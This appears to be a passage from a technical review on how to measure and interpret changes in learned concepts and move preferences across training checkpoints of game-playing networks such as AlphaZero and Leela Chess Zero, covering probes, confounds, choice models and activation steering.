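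For the probes, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards per pattern, some containing the pattern and some not. To test play, they built 100 boards per pattern on a 9x9 grid. On each board, the opponent threatens to break the pattern, and the agent must give the right reply or lose the game. They tested both the policy alone and the full program with search on these boards. For dead and captured cells, they let the agent play out the game against itself and checked whether it ever filled one.

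The agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training, first with search and later from the policy alone. The probability of the right move had started to rise even earlier, before the agent chose that move reliably. Probe accuracy improved last, although both measures levelled off near the end of training. The researchers concluded from this order that the search found the useful moves first.

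That conclusion is plausible, since training works this way, but the tests may overstate the knowledge in the search. On a board where the wrong reply loses almost at once, a program can find the right one by looking a couple of moves ahead, without any general idea of a bridge. The comparison with the probes is also rough, because the researchers dated the start of learning from the first 5% improvement over the initial value, which may be easier to reach on a test of play than on a probe.

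Lovering and colleagues found no clear order among the concepts. The network has no built-in knowledge of which cells are neighbours. Its first layer assigns each cell a list of numbers, and neighbouring cells began to have similar lists only about halfway through training, after the agent's play had started to improve. In chess, by contrast, material came clearly before king safety, so an order found in one game may not carry over to another.

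At the end of training, the agent still made useless moves, filling dead or captured cells in about 25% of the tests. Probes also detected these concepts less accurately than the others, so part of the problem may be that the agent doesn't recognize such cells. But Lovering and colleagues point to the reward, which is the same for a quick win as for a slow one. When the agent is clearly winning, its value estimates for nearly all moves are close to 1, and it has no incentive to take the shortest path. In one such position, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 out of 100 continuations.

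The agent also passed fewer of the tests for useful patterns when the researchers removed the opponent's threat to win, because it often took a slower route to victory. The forced boards, which keep that threat, test whether the agent can use a bridge when it would otherwise lose. The unforced boards are closer to what a presence rate measures. A researcher who counted completed bridges in ordinary winning positions could therefore underestimate how well the agent knows the pattern.

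### Habits that networks pick up and drop

Some preferences rise during training and then disappear. In chess, after both players advance their king's pawns two squares, White can advance the queen's pawn (2.d4) or develop a knight (2.Nf3). AlphaZero quickly learned to play either move, then dropped the pawn move almost as quickly. This happened in the same short window in which the other openings appeared, so a researcher with checkpoints only at 20,000 and 200,000 steps would have missed it.

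There is a similar case in Go, where human players have worked out standard corner sequences called joseki. Lovering and colleagues mention that AlphaZero's developers saw it play common joseki during self-play and later abandon them, presumably because it had found better moves. A joseki requires both players to follow it, so it can disappear from self-play when one side finds a better reply, even if the other side would still play it. We therefore couldn't tell from a falling count of joseki which side had changed.

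The clearest report of habits appearing and disappearing during training is from agents that played Capture the Flag. Two teams compete to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and each match used a new, randomly generated map. Jaderberg and colleagues used an automatic method to group short stretches of similar play, so they didn't have to decide in advance which behaviours to look for. They could then recognise familiar tactics among the groups and count how often each occurred per game.

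The agents learned to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, then dropped this tactic midway through training. Defending the home base became most prominent later. Among published results, these are the closest to a presence rate tracked over time, because they count what agents did.

They are also hard to interpret, partly because they lack a baseline. An agent can follow a flag carrier only while a teammate has the flag, and how often that happens depends on the skill of everyone in the match. A better comparison would divide the time an agent spends following a carrier by the time a teammate has the flag.

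Another problem is that these agents' rewards, unlike AlphaZero's, changed during training. Each agent learned from its own internal reward, which put different weights on events such as capturing a flag. A second process adjusted those weights to win more matches. An agent might therefore have stopped following carriers because the events this led to now earned it less reward. The same process also replaced weaker agents in the population of 30 with altered copies of stronger ones, so a habit could disappear from the population without any agent unlearning it.

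Capture the Flag is in one respect a better place than chess to look for a real change in priorities, because changes in the reward weights could be compared with changes in behaviour. For example, if base defence became more common just after the reward for stopping an opposing flag carrier went up, that would suggest the higher reward was the cause.

### A language model learning tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders to track language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on text, as reinforcement learning taught them to name a legal move, or the best one, in tic-tac-toe. They saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, up to step 2,240.

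They trained the autoencoders on ordinary text so that the features would not simply mirror the game. At each checkpoint, they ran all 5,478 legal boards through the model and the autoencoder and compressed the results into a two-dimensional map. They then used the F-statistic to measure how cleanly various properties of the board separated along the map's main axis. The F-statistic compares differences between groups of boards with differences within each group, so a larger number means cleaner separation. The figures below are for a middle layer of the best-performing model.

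| Property of the board | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 366 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 1,686 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 181 | 194 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of one another | 26 | 9 | 12 |

The t-SNE maps suggest that the model's emphasis shifted from whose turn it is to the stage of the game, while strategy remained minor. Probes on the model's raw activations could read the turn and the stage perfectly both before and after training. Their scores for the strategic situation and for symmetry were imperfect and barely changed. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which information dominates the layer without adding or removing any. Some of the apparent shift may also come from t-SNE itself, which arranges the boards afresh at each checkpoint, so the main axis of one map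 need not match that of another.

The study also measured move choice, with a correction for chance much like the selection effect. The best-performing model chose a best move in 83.1% of positions with at most two legal moves and 63.6% of positions with at least five. A player choosing at random would succeed 76.0% of the time in the first group and 39.2% in the second, so the selection effects are 7.1 and 24.4 percentage points. As a share of the largest possible effect, the model's skill was 29.7% in the easy positions and 40.2% in the hard ones, the reverse of the order given by the raw success rates.

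Nagar and Tan then tested where in the network the move is chosen. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board, and overwrote its activations at one layer with those from the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they overwrote nothing. Activations from an unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12 cases. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

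So the middle layers, whose reorganisation produced the most striking numbers in the study, do not seem to determine the model's move. However, the researchers overwrote the activations only at the point in the text where the answer begins. The middle layers may still have influenced the move through the activations for earlier words, which the later layers can also use.

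## Why a rate can move without a change of priority

Suppose that the enemy queen is under attack after 20% of an early checkpoint's moves and 38% of a late one's, with each checkpoint playing its own games, and that detector error and chance can't account for the rise. The late checkpoint may still be no more inclined to attack queens than the early one. It may reach positions where attacks are easier to make, meet opponents who leave the queen exposed, or give higher probability to its top moves of every kind. The researcher can test most of these explanations with the checkpoints already saved.

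### Changed positions

The first test uses two sets of positions, one from the early checkpoint's games and one from the late checkpoint's, and has both checkpoints choose moves in each set. This gives four presence rates instead of two. The numbers here are invented.

| | Positions from the early checkpoint's games | Positions from the late checkpoint's games |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint's moves | 0.20 | 0.31 |
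| Late checkpoint's moves | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The original comparison used only the rates of 0.20 and 0.38. Switching from the early checkpoint's choices to the late one's raises the rate by 0.06 in the early positions and 0.07 in the late positions, so choices contribute an average of 0.065. Switching from the early positions to the late ones raises it by 0.11 with the early checkpoint's choices and 0.12 with the late one's, so positions contribute an average of 0.115. Together these make up the full rise of 0.18, almost two thirds of which comes from the positions.

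In general, let R(a, b) be the rate when checkpoint a moves in positions from b's games. Then

choices = ½[R(late, early) − R(early, early)] + ½[R(late, late) − R(early, late)]

positions = ½[R(early, late) − R(early, early)] + ½[R(late, late) − R(late, early)]

The researcher averages the two versions because the result depends on which change comes first. The average is a fair summary when the versions differ as little as they do here. If the late checkpoint's choices added 0.01 in one set and 0.20 in the other, the researcher should report both numbers, because the checkpoints would then differ mainly in one kind of position.

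Some of the 0.115 may be due only to attacks being easier to make in the late positions. If the baseline rate is 0.15 in the early set and 0.24 in the late one, the difference accounts for 0.09 of the 0.115. The part due to choices stays at 0.065, because the baseline within each set is the same for both checkpoints.

The part of the change attributed to positions can still reflect some strategy. A checkpoint might spend three moves driving the opponent's queen into the open before attacking it, and this method would count only the last move as its choice. To detect such plans, the researcher can start all checkpoints from the same positions, let each play ten moves against the same opponent, and count how often an attack occurs.

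### Changed opponents

In self-play, a checkpoint's opponent improves along with it, so the rate of queen attacks can fall because the opponent defends better. In another invented example, an early checkpoint has a chance to attack the queen in 50% of positions and takes 40% of those chances, so its rate is 20%. A late checkpoint, whose opponent guards the queen better, has a chance in only 20% of positions. It takes 70% of those chances, so its rate is 14%, even though it is more likely to attack when it can.

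In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to wrestle, fence and box. They explain that an opponent whose policy never changes is in effect part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary one-player task, but self-play keeps replacing that task with a new one. To see whether their agents had improved, they matched the final policy, after 70,000 updates, against frozen checkpoints from 2,000 updates onwards, with 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs.

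Counting concepts requires keeping the opponents fixed while the checkpoint varies. A single opponent isn't enough. If it leaves its queen undefended, the rate may rise as checkpoints learn to punish the mistake, while against a careful opponent the rate may not move at all. A reasonable panel would include an early checkpoint, a late one and an outside engine. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a small AlphaZero-style network against the engine Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. In each match, the network played each of 50 openings once as White and once as Black.

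Even against fixed opponents, different checkpoints can reach different positions. A stronger checkpoint reaches winning positions sooner, and in those positions the enemy queen may be easier to attack or may already have been captured. Separating changes in the network's choices from changes in the positions it faces is therefore useful for these games too.

### Concepts that cancel out in self-play

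Self-play averages are useless for some concepts. Material difference is one player's material minus the other's, so a position in which White is a knight ahead counts as +3 for White and −3 for Black. If the researcher counts every position from both sides, the two values cancel, and the average over any number of games is exactly zero, whether the checkpoint gives its pieces away or guards every pawn. The same happens with the Stockfish totals that McGrath and colleagues used for mobility, king safety and threats, because each is White's score minus Black's.

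Counting each position only for the player who has just moved doesn't solve the problem. If White takes a knight and Black immediately takes one back, the difference is +3 after White's move and 0 after Black's. The average is slightly positive, but it mostly reflects how much material the players capture per move. A rise could just mean that the checkpoints exchange more pieces.

Games against a fixed opponent avoid this cancellation if the researcher counts only from the checkpoint's side. The average material difference then shows whether the checkpoint is gaining material against that opponent. The researcher can also use one-sided versions of the concepts, such as the number of squares the checkpoint's own pieces can reach. These don't cancel, although in self-play they still depend on how well the other side restricts those pieces.

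### A more confident policy

Training usually concentrates a policy's probability on fewer moves, as it did with AlphaZero's openings. This concentration can change the presence rate even if the policy still ranks the moves in the same order.

Suppose a position has two reasonable moves, a knight move that attacks the queen and a pawn move that doesn't. The early policy gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so the log-odds of the knight move are log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If further training multiplies the log-odds by 3.4, they become about 1.38, and the knight move's probability rises to 0.80. The presence rate has risen by 20 percentage points, even though the policy preferred the knight move all along.

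With more than two moves, the equivalent change is to raise every probability to the same power β and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

q(m|s) = p(m|s)^β / Σ p(m′|s)^β

where the sum runs over all legal moves m′ in the position s. A β above 1 sharpens the policy and a β below 1 flattens it. The effect on a concept can go in either direction. In the earlier example with 20 legal moves, four attacking moves had a probability of 0.15 each and a quiet pawn move had 0.30. Sharpening that policy with β = 3.4 lowers the total probability of attacking the queen from 0.60 to about 0.27, because the single most likely move gains at the expense of all the others.

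To remove this effect, the researcher compares checkpoints at the same entropy. The researcher chooses a target, such as an average of 1.5 bits over the fixed set of positions, and finds the β that brings each checkpoint's policy to that average. Entropy falls steadily as β rises, so a simple numerical search can find the right value. The researcher then recalculates the presence rates from the adjusted policies. In the two-move example, the early policy has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the late one 0.72. Flattening the late policy to 0.97 bits removes the apparent rise by returning the probability of the knight move to 0.60.

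Each checkpoint should have one β for all positions. Adjusting each position separately would also erase real differences between positions, since one with an obvious recapture should have lower entropy than a quiet one. If a gap between the checkpoints remains after matching, a general rise in confidence can't explain it, and the policy must have changed how strongly it prefers some moves relative to others.

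Sharpening applies the same multiplier to every choice a policy makes. If it raises the rate of attacking the queen from 60% to 80%, the policy does in a sense favour the attack more, but the change has nothing to do with queens in particular. Comparing top moves provides a second check, because sharpening never changes which move is most likely.

This check should use a fixed set of positions, because confidence also affects which positions occur. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, varied the temperature at which AlphaZero agents drew their moves after a search. Temperature works like 1/β, so at a low value the agent nearly always plays its most probable move. At the lowest temperatures in Connect Four, the agents kept replaying a few games, and positions from those games made up 75–90% of all positions visited. Changing the temperature below 0.5 altered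 the mix of positions, but the probability of playing an optimal move began to drop only above 0.5.

### Game length, phase and resignation

Many concepts are common in one part of a game and rare in another. In another invented example, at both checkpoints, attacks on the queen follow 30% of moves in the middlegame and 10% of moves elsewhere. Middlegame positions make up 60% of the early checkpoint's games and 30% of the late one's. The overall rate then falls from 22% to 16%, although the rate within each phase stays the same.

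Training can change which phases of the game the data cover. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) started half of their self-play games from a store of 100 "high-regret" positions, which the agent had misjudged. They measured a position's regret as the average squared gap between the search's evaluations and the final result, from that position to the end of the game. In 9x9 Go, the stored positions were at first mostly 20 to 39 moves into the game, and the mix later shifted towards earlier positions. Othello and Hex showed the same tendency.

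Anyone counting concepts in those training games would count them in different phases of the game at different checkpoints. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the shift happened because stronger agents reach the complicated middle of a game sooner. If so, move number alone is an unreliable guide to phase, since move 20 of a strong agent's game may resemble move 30 of a weak one's.

Grouping positions by both move number and the material left on the board is safer. The researcher calculates the presence rate within each group, then averages the groups using the same weights at every checkpoint. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations. The comparison has to leave out any group that is empty at one of the checkpoints.

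When positions come from a checkpoint's own games, the material in them depends on its earlier moves, which makes grouping by material less reliable. If a late checkpoint attacks the queen to exchange it, many of its later positions will fall into the groups without queens, and comparisons within each group will miss part of what changed. A fixed set avoids this problem because the checkpoint's moves don't affect the starting positions.

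Resignation removes positions unevenly during training. AlphaZero's resignation threshold is an expected score of 5%, or a value estimate of −0.9. An untrained network's estimates are probably seldom that low, so early games mostly continue until checkmate, a draw or the limit of 512 plies. As the estimates become more extreme, more lost games end early. A concept typical of lost endings, such as a king chased across the board, would then become rarer in the data even if the network still played those endings the same way.

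The 20% of games that AlphaZero always played to the end can show whether a trend in the rate comes from resignation. A researcher can calculate the rate over these complete games, then recalculate it after cutting each one off where the program would have resigned. If the trend appears only in the shortened games, resignation produced it.

### Search and exploration noise

The same network can play very differently with and without search. Braun's chess network reached a rating of 1,658 with the policy alone, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the program KataGo gained about 1,762 Elo points from 512 walks through the search tree per move. A study should therefore report separate presence-rate curves for the policy's moves and the searched moves.

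Comparing the two curves can also help explain why a rate moved. If the policy's rate rises while the searched rate stays level, the policy has probably learned to predict moves that the search was already finding, as seems to have happened in Hex. If only the searched rate rises, a change in the value estimate is the more likely cause. The researcher can test this by running one search with the early checkpoint's move probabilities and the late checkpoint's value estimates, and another with the checkpoints swapped.

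A search budget that changes during training is another source of false trends. In Braun's run, visits per move in self-play rose in stages from 300 to 800, so the later training games came from a deeper search as well as a better network.

Changing the search can transform the games even if the network stays the same. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) modifies the search in Leela Chess Zero. Ordinary search keeps updating its estimate of the opponent's best replies for as long as it runs. Joshi's version stops updating after a set number of visits and then samples the replies in fixed proportions. This gives more weight to moves that work against an opponent who hasn't looked very far ahead.

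Joshi generated 100 self-play games at each setting, all with 1,000 visits per move. With ordinary search, both sides exchanged pieces quickly and most games ended in draws. When the search stopped revising replies after five visits, the games were full of trapped pieces, unequal exchanges and long-term sacrifices. Joshi estimates, from a quick scan rather than a systematic count, that "interesting" positions became 20 to 30 times more frequent. A researcher who saw only the games might have concluded that the network had learned to favor sacrifices.

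In one of these games, ordinary search chose a quiet rook move that kept the position balanced, but the modified search chose a pawn push. The network's value estimate after the pawn push was 0.004, or level, while a longer search gave −0.82, close to lost. The modified search chose the unusual move because the value estimate was wrong and a shallow search of the replies did not correct it.

More search can also change a program's style of play. Joshi also tested ordinary search in games where the program starts without a queen, against a fixed opponent. It won 23.4% of games with 100 visits per move, 35.3% with 800 and 25.4% with 20,000. Joshi explains that at high visit counts the program starts to play like the strongest engines in normal chess, which do worse at a handicap. In such games, a rate that changes between two search budgets may reflect different assumptions about the opponent.

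Noise usually weakens a trend without creating one. In AlphaZero's self-play, noise makes up a quarter of the move probabilities that guide the search, and on average it favours no legal move over another. If the program chose its moves directly from these probabilities, the noise would therefore shrink every selection effect by a quarter. The search corrects some of this, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

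Random choice after the search has a more visible effect. When Joshi raised the temperature in ordinary self-play, the ratio of decisive games to draws rose from 0.05 to 1.38. Checkpoints remain comparable if the temperature stays the same throughout training, but a change in temperature is another reason to generate new games, all at one setting, instead of counting stored ones.

### The training schedule

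A curve can also bend because the people training the network changed something, most commonly the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. McGrath and colleagues started it at 0.2 and cut it to a tenth of its previous value after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps.

Some of the results change soon after the first learning-rate cut, at 100,000 steps. Probe accuracy for Stockfish's total score levels off at about 128,000 steps, and imbalance becomes harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000. This could be a coincidence, and telling would require another run on a different schedule. The cleanest test would start two runs from the checkpoint at 90,000 steps and cut the learning rate at 100,000 in only one of them, since a change that appeared in both would not come from the cut.

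A rate can also move because the training games change. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that the Go program Leela Zero at various points trained on games from the stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably made it learn faster. A sudden change in its style at one of those points could have come from imitating those games. In Braun's run, the store of past positions grew from 600,000 towards 20 million. A larger store keeps games from earlier checkpoints in the training data for longer, so a habit might fade more slowly late in training simply because the network is still learning from old games.

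Plotting the rate against playing strength as well as training steps helps to separate these effects. Suppose two runs reach a presence rate of 30% at 60,000 and 120,000 steps, but both are rated about 1,900 when they do. Their schedules would then explain the difference in timing, and the concept would seem to become common at a certain level of play. If their ratings at 30% were very different, the change would depend on something other than general strength.

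The ratings have to come from games against fixed opponents, and from the same kind of play as the presence rate, whether policy alone or search. They are accurate enough to separate checkpoints far apart in training, but usually not neighbouring ones. Braun's 100-game matches gave 95% intervals of roughly 50 points on either side, and the policy's rating was 1,658 when Stockfish could examine 1,000 positions per move and 1,717 when it could examine 2,000.

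Matching on strength doesn't show that strength caused the change. If attacking queens helped make the network stronger, the rate of queen attacks and the network's strength will rise together whichever came first. A rate that changes while strength stays level is more revealing, because the network has then replaced one way of playing with another that works equally well.

### Reading the curve that remains

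A rise that remains after these checks means the later checkpoint gives queen-attacking moves more weight relative to the alternatives in the same positions. The network may have acquired a priority for such attacks, but it may instead have begun to detect good attacks that it used to miss, or it may make more of them only as a by-product of another habit.

A fall has at least as many possible causes. The network may have found better ways to win, stopped making useless attacks while still making useful ones, or forgotten something. Neumann and Gros tracked the errors in the value estimates of their largest network for Oware, a seed-capturing game. On early-game positions, the errors shrank at first and then grew again towards the end of training, while on late-game positions they kept shrinking. If a concept becomes rarer mainly in one phase of the game as the value estimates for that phase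 get worse, forgetting is a more likely explanation than a new priority.

A peak often marks a useful habit that training later replaces with a better one. Plaat reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, at first favoured a weak corner move in Go, then a better corner sequence after ten more hours of training, and then stronger variations. The count of any one of these sequences could rise and fall while the aim of getting a good result in the corner stayed the same. Grouping the sequences by what they achieve would show this, because the group's count would stay high as one sequence replaced another. The rise and the fall can also have different causes. For example, a network may attack more as it learns to see attacks, then less as it learns to reject the bad ones.

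A plateau may mean that the network's preferences have settled. The checkpoint may also already attack the queen at nearly every opportunity, so the attack rate can hardly rise, or more frequent attacks in the middlegame may be offset by rarer ones in the endgame. Late in training, the learning rate may be too small for much to change. AlphaZero's learning rate after its fourth cut was one ten-thousandth of its starting value. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can check how often successive checkpoints choose different moves in the same positions. If they often do while the attack rate stays level, the network's play is still changing in ways that this concept doesn't capture.

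## Testing whether a trend reflects a learned priority

If attacks on the queen still become more common after all these checks, the network may have come to favour attacks, or it may only have learned when they are good. Positions where an attack is the best move can't distinguish these explanations, because every strong player attacks there. The Hex boards of Lovering and colleagues have the same limit, because on most of them any other reply loses. To reveal a priority, a position has to make the checkpoint give up one concept for another.

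### Positions where two concepts conflict

Suppose White can win a pawn with the queen or bring a knight back to guard the king, and a strong engine rates the two moves as equally good. Since neither move is stronger, a checkpoint that takes the pawn in most positions like this gives more weight to material than to king safety.

A researcher can find such positions by running an outside engine over an archive of games. The two moves should be close in strength, for example within 2 percentage points of expected score, and all other moves should be clearly worse. One move should gain material and the other should make the king safer, but neither should do both. The material gain has to last beyond the opponent's reply, since an immediate recapture may undo it. The material move should be slightly stronger in half of the positions and the king-safety move in the other half, so that small differences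 in strength cancel out.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) similarly compares pairs of moves to explain an engine's preference, looking for chess ideas that hold after one move but not the other. The same comparison would show whether the moves differ in an unintended way, such as only one of them giving check.

A checkpoint may also take the pawn because it doesn't detect the danger to its king. Each conflict position therefore needs two partner positions that differ from it by a piece or two. In one, White has no pawn to win and guarding the king is the only good move. In the other, the king is safe and winning the pawn is clearly best. A checkpoint that finds the right move in both can probably detect both a threat to the king and a winnable pawn in that kind of position.

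In an invented example, an early and a late checkpoint both pass the partner tests for 250 of 400 conflict positions. The early checkpoint takes the pawn in 160 of the 250 (64%) and the late one in 100 (40%). Better recognition probably doesn't explain this shift towards king safety, because the early checkpoint already guarded the king when no other goal competed with king safety.

Two moves that are equally good for a strong engine may not be equally good for a weak checkpoint. An early checkpoint might be able to win with an extra pawn but not be able to exploit having a safer king, in which case taking the pawn would be the right choice. To check whether the moves are equally good for the checkpoint, the researcher can have it play out a sample of the positions after each move, against the same opponent, and compare the results.

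### A model of move choice

Strict conflicts are rare, and each covers only two concepts. A conditional logit model can estimate the same trade-offs from ordinary positions, with many concepts at once. It gives each legal move a score:

u(s, m) = w₁Δc₁(s, m) + w₂Δc₂(s, m) + … + g·q(s, m)

Here Δc₁(s, m) is the amount by which move m changes the first concept in position s, and so on for the others. The term q(s, m) is the quality of the move, measured by an outside engine in percentage points of expected score. The model turns the scores into probabilities:

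P(m|s) = exp(u(s, m)) / Σ exp(u(s, m′))

where the sum runs over all legal moves m′. For each checkpoint, the researcher finds the weights w and g that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the checkpoint's own policy p, by maximising

Σₛ Σₘ p(m|s) log P(m|s)

If two moves in the same position differ only in that the first attacks the queen, their scores differ by w, the weight for attacking the queen, and the first move is exp(w) times as probable as the second. A weight of 0.7 therefore about doubles the odds of the move (exp(0.7) ≈ 2.01), a weight of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a weight of −0.7 about halves them. For a concept such as mobility, the odds change by this factor for each unit, so every checkpoint must use the same unit.

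The model can also account for by-products. In the running example, a policy that favours knight moves towards the centre attacks the queen more often by accident. If the researcher includes "moves a knight towards the centre" as a concept, the fit can separate the two effects using central knight moves that don't attack the queen and attacks by other pieces. The weight for attacking the queen should then be close to zero. However, if two concepts always occur together, the fit can't separate their effects.

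The weights resemble those that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's value estimate, but they describe which moves a checkpoint chooses rather than how it evaluates positions. Sharpening a policy, which makes it more confident, multiplies every weight by the same factor, including the weight for quality, so the ratios between weights are more informative than the weights themselves. The table uses invented numbers to show an early checkpoint and three ways a later one might differ.

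| Checkpoint | Weight for gaining material | Weight for a safer king | Weight per point of expected score | Points given up for a safer king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 |
| Late, more confident | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Late, better at judging moves | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| Late, with a different emphasis | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 14 |

The last column divides the weight for a safer king by the weight for quality. At the early checkpoint, a move that makes the king safer is as probable as one that doesn't but is 7 points better. King safety overtakes material only in the bottom row. Even this could happen because the network has learned to recognise an exposed king, since a concept that a checkpoint can't detect will have a weight near zero. The partner positions are therefore still necessary.

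Economists use the conditional logit model to study human choices, such as whether commuters drive or take the train. The most similar method in games comes from *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007). Coulom treats each recorded move as a win for the team of features that describes it over the teams that describe the other legal moves, and calculates an Elo rating for every feature. A logit weight of 0.7 equals about 120 Elo points. The ratings were meant to give Go programs knowledge about moves, not to compare players.

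*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) comes closer to a conflict test. The networks had learned to find cheese in mazes where it always lay in a region at the top right. In other mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at some square, and the network has to choose one. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, the two-option version of the conditional logit, to the choices of 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each network.

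Two of the three weights had the same sign in every network. The networks were more likely to go for the cheese when it was fewer steps away and when it lay closer to the corner. The third weight, for the straight-line distance to the cheese, was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. The weights also varied in size, with the weight for the number of steps ranging from −0.28 to −1.61. Some of this variation may come from the different training regions, but it still suggests that a modest difference between two checkpoints from a single run is weak evidence of a learned change in priority.

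No published study seems to have fitted such a model to successive checkpoints of a game-playing network, so its use here is adapted from the study of human choice.

### How much a concept helps the network win

A concept can be useful to a network without deciding many of its moves. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured usefulness directly, using the small network that evaluates chess positions for Stockfish 15.1. For each of six concepts, they removed every position containing the concept from the training data, trained a new network, and played 9,000 games between the new network and the normal one.

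| Concept removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and its Elo loss is too small to distinguish from zero. They then trained three types of probe on the normal network and compared each concept's probe accuracy with the Elo points lost. The correlations were between 0.68 and 0.73. The queen concept scored highest on both measures and the dark-squared pawns lowest. However, probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered the Elo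 rating by about twice as many points.

The correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 when the researchers used the drop in probe accuracy from the normal network to the one trained without the concept. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network didn't improve the correlations. With only six concepts, these figures are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from −0.20 to 0.97, and for 0.92 it runs from 0.43 to 0.99.

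In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess board from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it. As training went on, the rebuilt boards showed more clearly whether White had a queen, so the 32 numbers must have contained that information. But the accuracy of a linear probe on those numbers levelled off and then fell. A small neural network probe tracked the information much better. A falling curve from a linear probe may therefore mean that later checkpoints store a concept more compactly, not that they use it less.

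Removing a concept from training also changed how the networks valued pieces. A network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued the queen at about half a pawn less. Without the bishop pair, the network undervalued the second bishop, but without the knight pair it overvalued the second knight. A network trained without a concept can thus behave as if it favoured that concept, presumably because it extrapolates from other positions. Training on pairs of knights seems to have made the normal network value them less.

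Elo losses are most useful when a researcher compares them with the weights from the choice model. If a concept has a large weight but removing it barely lowers the network's Elo, this would suggest a habit that does little to help the network win.

The choice model assumes that the researcher's definition of a concept is close to the network's, which may not be true. An earlier study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023), compared Stockfish's neural network with its older hand-written evaluation. It used Shapley values, which measure how much a concept adds to a prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts. The hand-written king-safety formula had a value of 0.086 in predicting the hand-written evaluation but only 0.019 in predicting the network's.

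When the researchers looked at positions where the two evaluations strongly disagreed, they found that the network assessed attacks on the king more realistically. They concluded that it had found a better way to evaluate king safety, which the old formula doesn't capture. A late checkpoint's weight for king safety could likewise fall because its evaluation had moved away from the formula, even if king safety remained just as important to its play. Repeating the conflict test with positions that strong players have labelled would help to rule out this explanation.

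### Steering Leela against its preference for safety

If caution causes a network to choose certain moves, making it less cautious should change those moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this in Leela Chess Zero. They first obtained a policy from each of the network's 15 layers by leaving out the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the part that outputs moves. They then calculated each policy's expected concept change on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines.

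The early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, which created threats or exposed the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Many concepts are zero in many positions, which makes their sizes hard to compare, so only the trend for each concept is informative.

The shift towards safety could explain why the final policy fails 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solves, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the winning move is still the favourite just before the last step of the final layer.

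To test whether the intermediate layers had found these solutions by luck, the researchers cut a single connection that carries information from the winning side's second move back to its first. They examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the second-to-last layer favoured the solution and the network showed signs of looking ahead. The cut removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut another strong connection in the same part of the network. Looking ahead therefore contributed to at least some of the solutions.

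They then steered the network, which means changing its activations while it processes a position:

1. Choose a concept, such as the opponent's threats. On 10,000 ordinary positions, calculate how a small change to each activation in one layer would change the final policy's expected concept change.
2. Average the results into a single direction, a list of 768 numbers.
3. While the network works on a puzzle, add or subtract a multiple of this direction at every square of the board, and let the later layers continue as usual.

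The best result came from the second-to-last layer, where the researchers moved the activations by half their average length to make the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network's success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that also appeared in the general set.

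The best safety concepts did far better than 50 random directions tested as a control with the same procedure. This is good evidence that the network's preference for safety contributes to its mistakes on these puzzles rather than just accompanying them.

### Objections to steering and removal

Sandmann and colleagues tried many combinations of concept, layer and strength, so the best one could look good by luck. To check this, they chose the combination on a random half of the general puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The average success rate on the test halves was 92.3%, almost the same as before. In 180 of the 200 repeats, the chosen combination used the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer.

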